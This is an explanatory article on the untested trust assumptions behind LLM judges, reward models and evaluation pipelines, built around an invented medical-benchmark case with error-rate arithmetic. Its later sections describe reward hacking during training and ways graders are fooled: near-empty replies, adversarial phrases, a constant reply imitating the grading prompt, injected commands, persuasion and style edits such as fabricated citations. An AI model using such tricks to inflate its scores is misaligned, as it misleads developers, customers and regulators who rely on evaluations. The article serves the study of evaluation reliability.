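# Hidden trust assumptions in automated graders, reward models and external evaluators

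## What it means for an evaluation to rest on trust

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a test in which someone gives the model a set of inputs, scores the outputs by some rule, and publishes a number or a finding. Developers cite evaluations when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and governments consult them when they consider safety rules. Scoring is easy when every question is multiple choice, but much of what large language models (LLMs) now produce, such as a free-text diagnosis or a summary of a patient's notes, has no answer key. Experts can score these outputs, but they are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers have handed much of the work to software, very often a second LLM that reads and marks the first one's answer.

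The evaluation pipeline is everything between a question about a model and the published answer: the tasks, the model, the software that runs the test, the grader, the analysis and the report. The grader is the person, program or model that assigns the score, and the graded model is the model whose output the grader scores. A trust assumption is a condition that must hold for an evaluation's conclusion to follow, but that the evaluation does not test.

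### From question to press release

In an invented case, a developer announces that its new model correctly answers 50% of 1,000 hard medical questions. Another language model graded the answers. The developer adds that an outside organisation reviewed the tests.

Doctors wrote the questions and a reference answer for each. A program called the evaluation harness sent every question to the model and stored the reply. The harness then gave the question, the reference answer and the reply to the grading model, with an instruction to return "correct" or "incorrect". More code converted those words to ones and zeros, applied some rule to cut-off or missing replies, and took the average. An employee copied the average into a technical report. Someone in the communications department then copied it into a press release, in a sentence that didn't mention the grader, the harness or the rule for missing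 replies.

A reader will take the 50% to mean that the model on sale gets about half of such questions right. For that to follow, at least these seven premises must be true:

1. The grader is accurate. It accepts the answers that competent doctors would accept and rejects the ones they would reject.
2. Wording alone cannot sway the grader. Two replies with the same medical content get the same verdict, however long, confident or polished they are.
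3. The grader stays accurate when a model trains against it. If the developer used this grader or a similar one in training, its verdicts on the resulting model are as reliable as its verdicts on any other.
4. The grader is independent of the graded model. The two do not share blind spots, the grader does not favour its own answers or a relative's, and the pair do not work toward some end of their own.
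5. The software recorded what happened. The stored replies are the ones the model gave, and the code computed the score that the documentation describes.
6. The tested model is the released one, with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), settings, tools and safeguards that customers get.
7. Any outside reviewer saw enough to find a problem and was free to speak about it.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains why checking these separately may not be enough. Evaluation arguments are usually chains, and support for each link does not automatically carry over to the whole. Suppose the developer shows that its grader agreed with doctors on 200 short answers from last year's model. That is evidence that the grader is accurate, but the new model writes long answers and may have trained against the grader since then. To combine the earlier study with the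 new model's results, the two must match in what was measured, on which population, under which conditions and when. Where they differ, someone has to provide separate evidence that the difference is harmless.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers have distinguished between trusted and trustworthy components for decades. *Security Engineering*, Anderson's standard textbook, defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. For example, an intelligence officer who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

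The grading model in the medical case is trusted in this sense because of its position in the pipeline, whatever anyone thinks of its quality. If it is wrong, the 50% is wrong. The same is true of the harness and of the employee who chose which version of the model to test. The outside reviewer differs slightly because the score would stand without the review, but the reviewer also becomes a trusted part for any reader who relies on the review.

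A developer can offer evidence that a trusted part deserves the trust. Anderson's textbook uses the term assurance for an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. The estimate can draw on who built the system and how, and on technical records such as failure rates and bug reports. The phrase "in a particular way" matters for graders because a low error rate on ordinary answers gives assurance about those answers, but much less about answers that a model has learned, over many rounds of training, to tailor to what the grader scores highly.

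### Kinds of grader

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and humans. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers that its author did not foresee. In a simulated airline booking, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the test marked it as a failure. Human experts set the standard for quality but are the most expensive graders. Models can grade free text and scale well, but their verdicts can vary between runs, and someone has to calibrate them against human judgments.

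The simplest program compares strings. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) works through a case similar to the invented one, in which the company's reasoning model o4-mini answers 100 clinical questions with a single phrase each. An exact match rejects "gouty arthritis" where the reference answer is "gout", so the guide blends two programs, giving 85% of the weight to a measure of textual similarity and 15% to the exact match. Under the blend, "gallstone ileus" earns only 0.82 against "gall stone ileus", though they differ only by a space. "Hypopituitarism" earns 0.48 against "pituitary adenoma", though a failing gland and a tumour are different findings. In the first run, only 16 of the 100 answers matched exactly and earned full marks, but the code printed an "accuracy" of 0.57. A doctor grading the same answers would probably have arrived at a figure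 different from both 16% and 57%.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function, written in simplified notation as R = P(X, C). X is the set of samples under evaluation, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps worked examples), and R is the result. The judge gives a single sample an absolute score, states a preference between two, or ranks three or more. In the medical case, X is a single reply, and C contains the question, the reference answer and the instruction. Because R depends on C as well as on the reply, a developer can change the score by rewriting the grading prompt, without changing the graded model.

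The judge outputs text, and code has to extract a verdict from it. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a product the company is now retiring, specifies that a non-numeric output from a scoring model counts as 0, so a good answer with a garbled verdict looks the same as a bad answer in the final average.

A rubric grader scores an answer against a written list of criteria, often weighted. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might add points for naming a heart attack and for advising an emergency call, and deduct points for recommending a dangerous drug. The grader, usually an LLM judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Rubrics break a vague judgement into smaller ones, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and their weights.

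A verifier is a grader that returns pass or fail. It may run software tests, check an output against a known answer, or query a model, so the grading model in the medical case is both an LLM judge and a verifier. A reward model predicts which outputs people prefer, based on training on human comparisons. It returns only a number, which developers use to train another model.

### How a grade becomes a training reward

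In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. In a common version, the push on each answer equals its score minus the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the two accepted answers get a push of +0.5 and the two rejected ones get −0.5. Suppose one of the accepted answers is wrong and the grader missed the error. It gets the same push as the correct one, because the calculation uses only the grader's scores. Over many thousands of rounds, the model shifts toward the kinds of answers the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

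The same software can both test a model and train it. OpenAI documents one set of graders for both uses and describes the number that a scoring model returns as the reward value. It also warns of "grader hacking", in which a model in training learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses and so gets high scores from model graders but low scores from human experts. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats test scores and training rewards as related cases of one problem, which is that optimising a proxy can make it a worse measure of what it stands for.

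### Stated assumptions, hidden assumptions and noise

No evaluation can test everything it depends on, but an untested assumption is not a serious fault if readers know about it. OpenAI's clinical guide discloses one well. It says that checking its reference answers is critical for any real use, then states, "Here, we will trust the dataset quality." This tells a sceptical reader where to look. If the guide had relied on the dataset without saying so, the assumption would have been hidden.

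Published scores often lack any such sentence about the grader. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a typical claim such as "Agent X achieves 82%" on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) cannot be read as 82% of the intended ability until someone has assessed the step from raw score to judgement. If nobody has, whoever reports the score should say so, rather than assume the step is valid or invent a number for its reliability.

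A reader who has only the paper describing a test also has to trust that the test's code matches the description. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, recorded the behaviour described in each benchmark's paper or documentation separately from the behaviour of the released software, and logged how it resolved cases where the two were incomplete or inconsistent.

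One remedy is a standard list of questions. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) offers 45 for anyone who reports results from an LLM judge. It borrows a chain from measurement theory that runs from a concept, through an indicator, to a score. In the medical case, the concept might be "sound clinical judgement", the indicator is the LLM judge, and the score is 50%. The questions cover, among other things, what the grading criteria leave out, which judge models and prompts the evaluators tried before settling on one, and how they computed the final score. Answering them makes hidden assumptions explicit, though it doesn't make the judge accurate.

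Measurement noise is a separate problem, and statistical methods handle it well. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different average. In the clinical guide, three runs of o4-mini on the same questions scored 0.572, 0.586 and 0.570. For a score of 50% on 1,000 questions, the usual 95% interval is about 47% to 53%, and more questions or more runs will narrow it.

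Adding more questions does not correct the error caused by wrongly assuming that the grader is accurate. Suppose the model answered 444 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers. The grader then accepts 444 correct answers and about 56 wrong ones, for a score of 50%. The true score of 44% lies outside the published interval. With 100,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about a third of a point on either side of 50%, but the error of nearly six points would remain.

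*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A benchmark score does not show whether the model earned the credit, whether the recorded outcome reflects what happened, or whether the result would recur. Rerunning the test can settle whether the result recurs, but someone has to read the transcripts and the grading code to find out whether the credit was earned. Many publications omit even the statistical checks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

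### How widely models grade models

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) counted the evaluation methods used in 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Yang and colleagues also used language models to do the counting. They acknowledge this dependence and tested it on 110 papers that researchers annotated by hand. The models' labels matched the researchers' 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge.

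The use of LLM judges has also grown in medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 eligible studies that used them on clinical or health tasks. Seven were from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The largest group, 54 studies, concerned clinical decision support, which includes diagnosis and triage. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies.

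Researchers have adopted automated judges faster than they have checked them. Yang and colleagues found that 254 (37%) of the 679 text-generation papers with an LLM judge explicitly compared its verdicts with human ones. Another 179 had collected both kinds of verdict but reported no comparison, so the cost of collecting human verdicts explains only part of the shortfall. In about three quarters of those 179 papers, the humans and the judge had scored at least one criterion in common. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found a lower rate in research on uncertainty quantification, which studies how to estimate a model's confidence in its own answers. There, 14 of the 61 papers that used an automated judge of any kind validated it against human judgements. The judges in the other 47 may have been accurate, but those papers report no direct comparison with human judgement.

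## Whether the grader is accurate

The developer in the medical case might defend its grading model by reporting that doctors checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 86% of them. The doctors' verdicts are the reference labels, which count as correct when the grader is tested. Agreement is the share of answers on which the grader's verdict matches the reference label. It has been the usual defence of LLM judges since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made them popular. The judges in that paper matched experts about 85% of the time.

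Suppose the model's true score is 40%, and the grader treats its 1,000 replies like this:

| Doctors' verdict | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The grader matches the doctors on 380 + 480 = 860 replies, which gives the 86% agreement. The published score is 50%, ten points too high, because the grader passed 120 wrong answers and failed only 20 right ones. These two kinds of error partly cancel in the score, but the agreement rate counts them together, so you can't tell from it whether the grader is too lenient or too strict.

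A reader needs two rates to see how a grader errs. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, here 120 out of 600, or 20%. The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 20 out of 400, or 5%. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, shows that real judges can make one kind of error far more often than the other. In one configuration, the judge Fanar missed about 14 violations for every compliant response it wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT's wrong flags outnumbered its missed violations.

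Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if agreement is r, the score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 86% agreement that is 14 points, so two models would have to differ by more than 28 points before the grader was certain to rank them correctly. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and to guarantee the correct ranking for those, agreement would have to be above 99% on every model. These are worst cases, and most graders will do better, but a reader can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether this one does.

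### Agreement by luck

A grader can also agree with experts most of the time without reading what it grades. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used 1,600 machine-written summaries that experts had rated for fluency from 1 to 5. The median expert rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched the median that often. The judges Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 matched it on only 13% and 25% of the summaries. Yet their unrounded scores had a modest positive correlation with the experts' ratings, which a constant answer can't have.

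Chance-corrected statistics deal with this. The most common is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own overall acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. In the medical case, the grader accepts 50% of replies and the doctors accept 40%. By chance, they would both accept 20% and both reject 30%, so expected agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. The judge that always answers 5 gets a kappa of zero. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, reported accuracy and kappa for an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, that marked school science answers. With two possible grades, accuracy was 76% and kappa was 0.51. With five grades, they fell to 57% and 0.34.

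Kappa is still an average over whatever answers the testers included. If 90% of those answers are easy to grade, a grader that gets all of them right and decides the rest by coin toss will show 95% agreement. If two strong models differ only on the hard 10%, that grader is nearly useless for comparing them.

### Correcting the score, and what the correction assumes

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true score. The observed score is 0.95 × (true score) + 0.20 × (1 − true score), because the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Solving for the true score gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

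true score = (observed score − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.40.

A second developer submits a model to the same test. It too has a true score of 40%, but its wrong answers are more plausible, and the grader accepts 30% of them instead of 20%. The grader accepts 380 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so the second model scores 56%. A league table would show it six points ahead of an equally good rival. A fair comparison requires the grader's error rates to be equal across models, in addition to the same questions and the same grader.

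The correction doesn't help if it also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both models. Applying the first model's error rates to the second gives (0.56 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.48, so the false lead grows from six points to eight. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The correction divides any mismatch in false-positive rates by J, so with a J of 0.3, a six-point distortion would become twenty.

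*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true scores. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

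Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and treating a large difference as a warning. In biology the warning would have worked. In mathematics the two models were almost exactly tied and the diagnostics looked acceptable, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with high confidence. A small difference in J is therefore weak evidence that a close comparison is sound.

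### Accuracy depends on what the grader is reading

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, split judge accuracy by type of error. They had GPT-4o expand correct answers to 2,092 public questions into short explanations, then write a version of each with one planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim, or an omitted qualification. Seven judges, all from 2025 or earlier, had to pick the better answer in each pair. On the full set, most judges exceeded 90% on most measures.

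A harder set of 139 pairs separated the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best overall, at 76.3%, but it chose correctly on only 36.7% of the pairs where the flaw was an omission. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, the third-weakest and weakest judges overall, did best on omissions, with 56.7% and 51.7%. There were only 30 omission pairs, and the interval around Sonnet's figure runs from 23% to 52%, so the exact ranking is unreliable. It is safer to conclude only that no judge reliably noticed what an answer left out, which in a medical answer could be a warning not to combine two drugs.

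Li and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write some of the flawed answers in place of GPT-4o. The errors matched GPT-4o's in type and subtlety, but judges' accuracy was up to 40 points lower. This suggests that a grader's error rate can depend heavily on which model wrote the wrong answers, which is directly relevant to the second model in the medical case. Judges were also less accurate on a benchmark that adds misleading surface features to the answers. The average drop ranged from 10.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done fairly well on the ordinary version.

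Safety testing is harder for judges. Researchers send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful content, and a judge decides whether each response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four specialised safety judges against 6,642 human labels, covering responses from four open models to five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model they were grading. On responses to undisguised harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B.

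Errors like these can distort comparisons between attacks. Some attacks generate thousands of responses and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses is 63%. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

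The near-chance result has a narrower scope than the title suggests. To save labour, the researchers collected human labels only for responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are common and easy to classify. The study also tested only four small specialised models as judges, and no frontier models. The study shows that these judges fail on the doubtful cases, which decide an attack's reported success, but not that they misclassify half of all responses.

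### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce errors, but it helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously about some harmful behaviours but were consistently wrong about them.

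In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compared the majority verdicts of panels of 5 to 17 judges with reference labels on five benchmarks. The two differed on 19% to 37% of items, including some on which at least 80% of the panel agreed. Their method gives each item a risk score without using reference labels. The score rises when the panel has no clear preference between the answers, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict, and when swapping the order of the answers or rewording the rubric changes the verdicts.

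Keeping only the half of the items with the lowest risk scores cut the error rate from 23% to 6% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 34% to 20% on Chatbot Arena, where the reference label is a human preference. The scores help someone decide which verdicts to send to an expert. They can't show that the remaining verdicts are correct, because a panel that shares a confident and stable mistake will get a low risk score.

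### Combining a few expert labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses experts to measure the grader's error on the model being tested. In the medical case, doctors grade a random 200 of the 1,000 replies. They accept 80 and the grader accepts 100, so the grader's acceptance rate is ten points too high. The grader accepts 50% of the other 800 replies, and subtracting the ten points gives an estimate of 40%.

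The method works without a theory of why the grader errs. As long as the sample is random and the doctors are right, the estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the grader is, though a bad grader makes it less precise. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the grader's verdicts and uses only the doctors' labels when the verdicts are uninformative. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it was the only method that showed with any confidence that Gemma was ahead, though it overstated the lead at about 15 points.

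The gain in precision is modest. The doctors' 200 labels alone would give a 95% interval of about ±6.8 points. Adding the grader's 800 verdicts, with the best weighting, narrows that to about ±5.1 points. The doctors could have achieved the same precision alone by grading about 350 replies in total.

Dorner and colleagues proved that even unlimited verdicts from the grader can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. For the grader in the medical case, ρ² is 0.54, so 200 labels could be as informative as about 435. Their main theorem shows that this factor can never exceed two if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a grader can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

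The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Both the true score and the judge's verdict are binary, such as right or wrong. A slightly weaker result covers judges that return a continuous score.
- The expert labels come from a random, independent sample of the questions.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The limit covers every such method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

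To see why the limit matters, suppose a stronger model answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly and the grader's verdicts are right 85% of the time. The grader then makes 150 mistakes, while the model makes 100. Even if the grader catches all 100 wrong answers, it must also reject 150 right ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. In this best case, 200 expert labels combined with the grader's verdicts estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 300 expert labels alone. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on two benchmarks, savings beyond a factor of two were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

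Without expert labels, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might grade 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, with only 84 of them right. Model A gets those 84 right plus 6 more, for a true score of 90, and Model B gets them right plus 11 more, for 95. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so A scores 94 and B scores 89. The reference answers that doctors wrote for the medical test protect it from this extreme case, provided the grader relies on them.

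Some methods need fewer labels because they assume more. Reusing one model's error rates for another requires no new labels, but it relies again on the assumption that failed in biology. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and can let them vary between regions of the output. The accuracy of such an estimate is limited by how well the tester knows those rates.

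### When the experts disagree

All of these repairs assume the expert's label is correct. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much can depend on which expert does the labeling. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and asked four recent models to respond. A good response would admit that information was missing or ask for it. The same four models then judged the responses, and two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 without knowing which model had written each one.

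The judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave credit to 66% to 84% of the sample, while one clinician gave credit to 52% and the other to 70%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the strictest judge was less lenient than the other clinician. The judges agreed poorly with a majority verdict that also included the author, a physician (kappa 0.20 to 0.43). This is a small study by one author, and the automatic deletion was crude, leaving 14 of the 33 distinct prompts in the sample still answerable. When the author kept only the responses where the deletion had removed something clinically relevant, the gap between the judges and the majority verdict widened from 21 points to 29. The judges are therefore probably too lenient, though how much depends on whose standard applies.

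He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied the same difficulty in software engineering, using people's ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes). Raters often disagreed. When six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages described the change, all six gave the same score to just 8.5% of the messages. Researchers usually treat the median rating as the ground truth, which He and colleagues call the "ground-truth illusion" because several ratings of a contested item may be defensible.

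Comparing the judge with the median human score also makes it look better, because the median smooths out individual raters' quirks and is easier to match than any one person's score. On code readability, nine students agreed with one another at 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic that handles many raters and ordered scales. The judge, Mistral Large, agreed with their median at 0.28, so it appeared to do better than people. A fairer test is to compare each student with the median of the other eight. On that test the students scored 0.40, higher than the judge's 0.28.

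Judges can also seem superhuman on the most contested items for a purely statistical reason. Selecting items because the raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will agree poorly on them. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a human rater and used the remaining raters to determine which items were contested, that human led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python.

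Frontier models did no better under the fairer comparison. Over all items, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored significantly below the held-out human on every criterion. On whether a commit message explained the reason for a change, for example, Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 and the held-out human scored 0.78. Ambiguity can't fully explain the gap, because the models also fell well short on summaries where every rater had given the same score. The models were run with prompts that earlier teams had chosen for older models, so better prompts might close some of the gap.

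Where experts disagree, a tester can compare the judge with each of them separately, as Afrasyab did, or give contested items less weight, as He and colleagues do in a summary score that sets random marking at 0 and human agreement at 1. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a probability for each possible verdict, including a tie. They also prove that these probabilities can't be recovered from labels that force raters to choose between answers A and B, however many labels are collected. A 60–40 split could mean that A is better in 60% of pairs and ties never occur, or that half the pairs are ties, with A better in 30% and B in 20%. The doctors in the medical case face the same restriction if they may only write "correct" or "incorrect", because they can't record that reasonable doctors could dispute an answer.

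## Whether wording alone can change a grade

Error rates like the medical grader's 20% and 5% come from ordinary replies, so they don't show how the grader would score a reply reworded to raise its grade. A robust grader gives the same grade when an answer's wording changes but its quality does not. That is, a robust grader J returns J(a′) = J(a) whenever a′ is a reworded version of answer a and a competent doctor would give both the same mark. A reply that names the wrong disease should fail regardless of its length or whether it says a specialist approved it.

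Accuracy is an average over the replies testers sampled, while robustness also concerns replies somebody could write. Suppose the grader passes any reply that contains a certain flattering sentence. If none of the replies the doctors checked contains it, their check will still show 86% agreement. A developer who discovers the sentence can add it to all 1,000 replies and score 100%.

Most studies of robustness report the average change in score or an attack success rate, here the share of manipulated answers whose score goes up. The success rate can mislead because it counts a rise of a tenth of a point the same as a rise from the lowest mark to the highest. Using either measure also assumes that the manipulation did not change the answer's quality.

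### Short phrases and constant replies

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the score of any text they followed. They ran the search on a small model, FlanT5-xl, with 40 summaries and 24 chat replies, then tried the phrases on new texts. Adding four words raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chat replies. Phrases designed for pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two texts, had much less effect, raising the altered text's chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. According to the researchers, comparisons are harder to manipulate because a phrase has to work against every possible rival text, rather than just raise a single number.

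Some of the phrases also raised scores from Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, though results on summaries were mixed. All four judges are small or old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

Wording can also inflate scores on public leaderboards that use pairwise comparison. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4, the null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the leader had 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the leader had 8.96. All three benchmarks used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

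The constant text worked by imitating the layout of the grading prompt, so the judge misread part of the submission as part of the test. The researchers first tried plain appeals for a high mark, which won less than 1% of comparisons. A handwritten version of the imitation won 76.8% with GPT-4 as the judge, but under 3% with two Llama 3 models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were less vulnerable because they were worse at following instructions. An automated search then tuned the text to each Llama judge and raised the win rate to 95%.

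### Near-empty answers

A judge that is given the correct answer should be harder to mislead, since it only has to check for a match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, after a model in training began to submit stock opening phrases instead of answers. They gave judges a question, a reference answer and a reply that contained no answer, such as a blank, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase alone, so the correct verdict was always "no". The table shows how often the judges output "yes" across ten such replies and five sets of reasoning questions, and their accuracy on a standard test of answer checking.

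| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty replies accepted, average | Near-empty replies accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The first four judges are within two points of one another on ordinary answers, yet one of them accepts eleven times as many near-empty replies as another. If GPT-4o's average carried over to the medical test, a model that gave near-empty replies to all 1,000 questions would score about 15%. Qwen2.5-72B accepted five times as many near-empty replies as the 7B model from the same family, so a larger judge is not necessarily safer. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

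### Persuasion and injected commands

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether rhetoric affects marks in mathematics, where it should not matter. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six benchmarks and added a persuasive line to each. The seven kinds of persuasion included flattery, pity, claims of expert approval and appeals to the judge's own past verdicts. Fourteen judges, the newest being GPT-4.1 mini, marked the solutions from 0 to 5.

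The effects were mostly small. Appeals to past verdicts had the largest effect, raising scores by an average of 3.6% in the cases where they raised them at all. The biggest rise in the detailed results was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o's marks moved by at most 4.2%, and appeals to pity lowered Qwen2.5-72B's marks on all six benchmarks. It is more worrying that, without any persuasion, Qwen2.5-72B gave these wrong solutions about 3.5 out of 5 on five of the six benchmarks, which is generous even allowing for partial credit.

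Injected commands and fake evaluations can move scores much further. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges with RobustJudge, a framework that combines 15 attacks and 7 defences. The judges were mostly open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Each of the eight tasks had only 20 to 30 items, so small differences between judges mean little. On translations, an attack that stacks several kinds of injected text raised scores by five to six points out of ten on all five open judges in the main comparison.

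RobustJudge also found comparison safer than scoring. On translations, the 15 attacks succeeded on average 60% to 72% of the time against scoring, depending on the judge, and 4% to 35% of the time against comparison. Some of the gap may come from how success is defined. An attack on scoring succeeds if the score rises by more than the measured change in quality, but an attack on comparison succeeds only if the manipulated text beats a reference translation.

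The success rate is a poor guide to how much an attack inflates the score, as two of the judges show. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-4o and 75% against DeepSeek-R1. The average score increase, after subtracting changes in quality, was about 1.2 points out of ten for GPT-4o and 5.6 for DeepSeek-R1.

### Edits to style

A person who read these submissions would notice most of the injected text, but changes of style are harder to spot. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a program that learns which style changes a given judge rewards. It starts from a good answer and chooses from eight kinds of edit, including extra length, a cheerful tone, formatting and emoji. Over 25 attempts, it uses the judge's scores to decide what to try next. Against five judges from late 2024 and 2025, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, it raised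 scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale.

Several of the edits that Yang and colleagues describe as preserving meaning probably don't. One adds an invented citation, another claims that earlier evaluators gave the answer top marks, and a third adds irrelevant facts. A careful human grader would mark an answer down for a fabricated source. Where such an edit raised the score, the judge rewarded a less trustworthy answer, which is worse than rewarding style.

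BITE's learning also accounts for only a small part of its gain. In a test on automated paper review, DeepSeek-R1's average score started at 5.67. Repeated rewriting for fluency and clarity raised it to 6.84, random choices among the eight edits to 7.31, and BITE to 7.63. Ordinary rewriting, which may have improved the text, was therefore enough to produce about 60% of the total rise. Keeping the best of many attempts also inflates the result, since the highest of 25 noisy scores will usually exceed the first even if the edits do nothing. With o3-mini, BITE raised the score only from 7.43 to 7.67.

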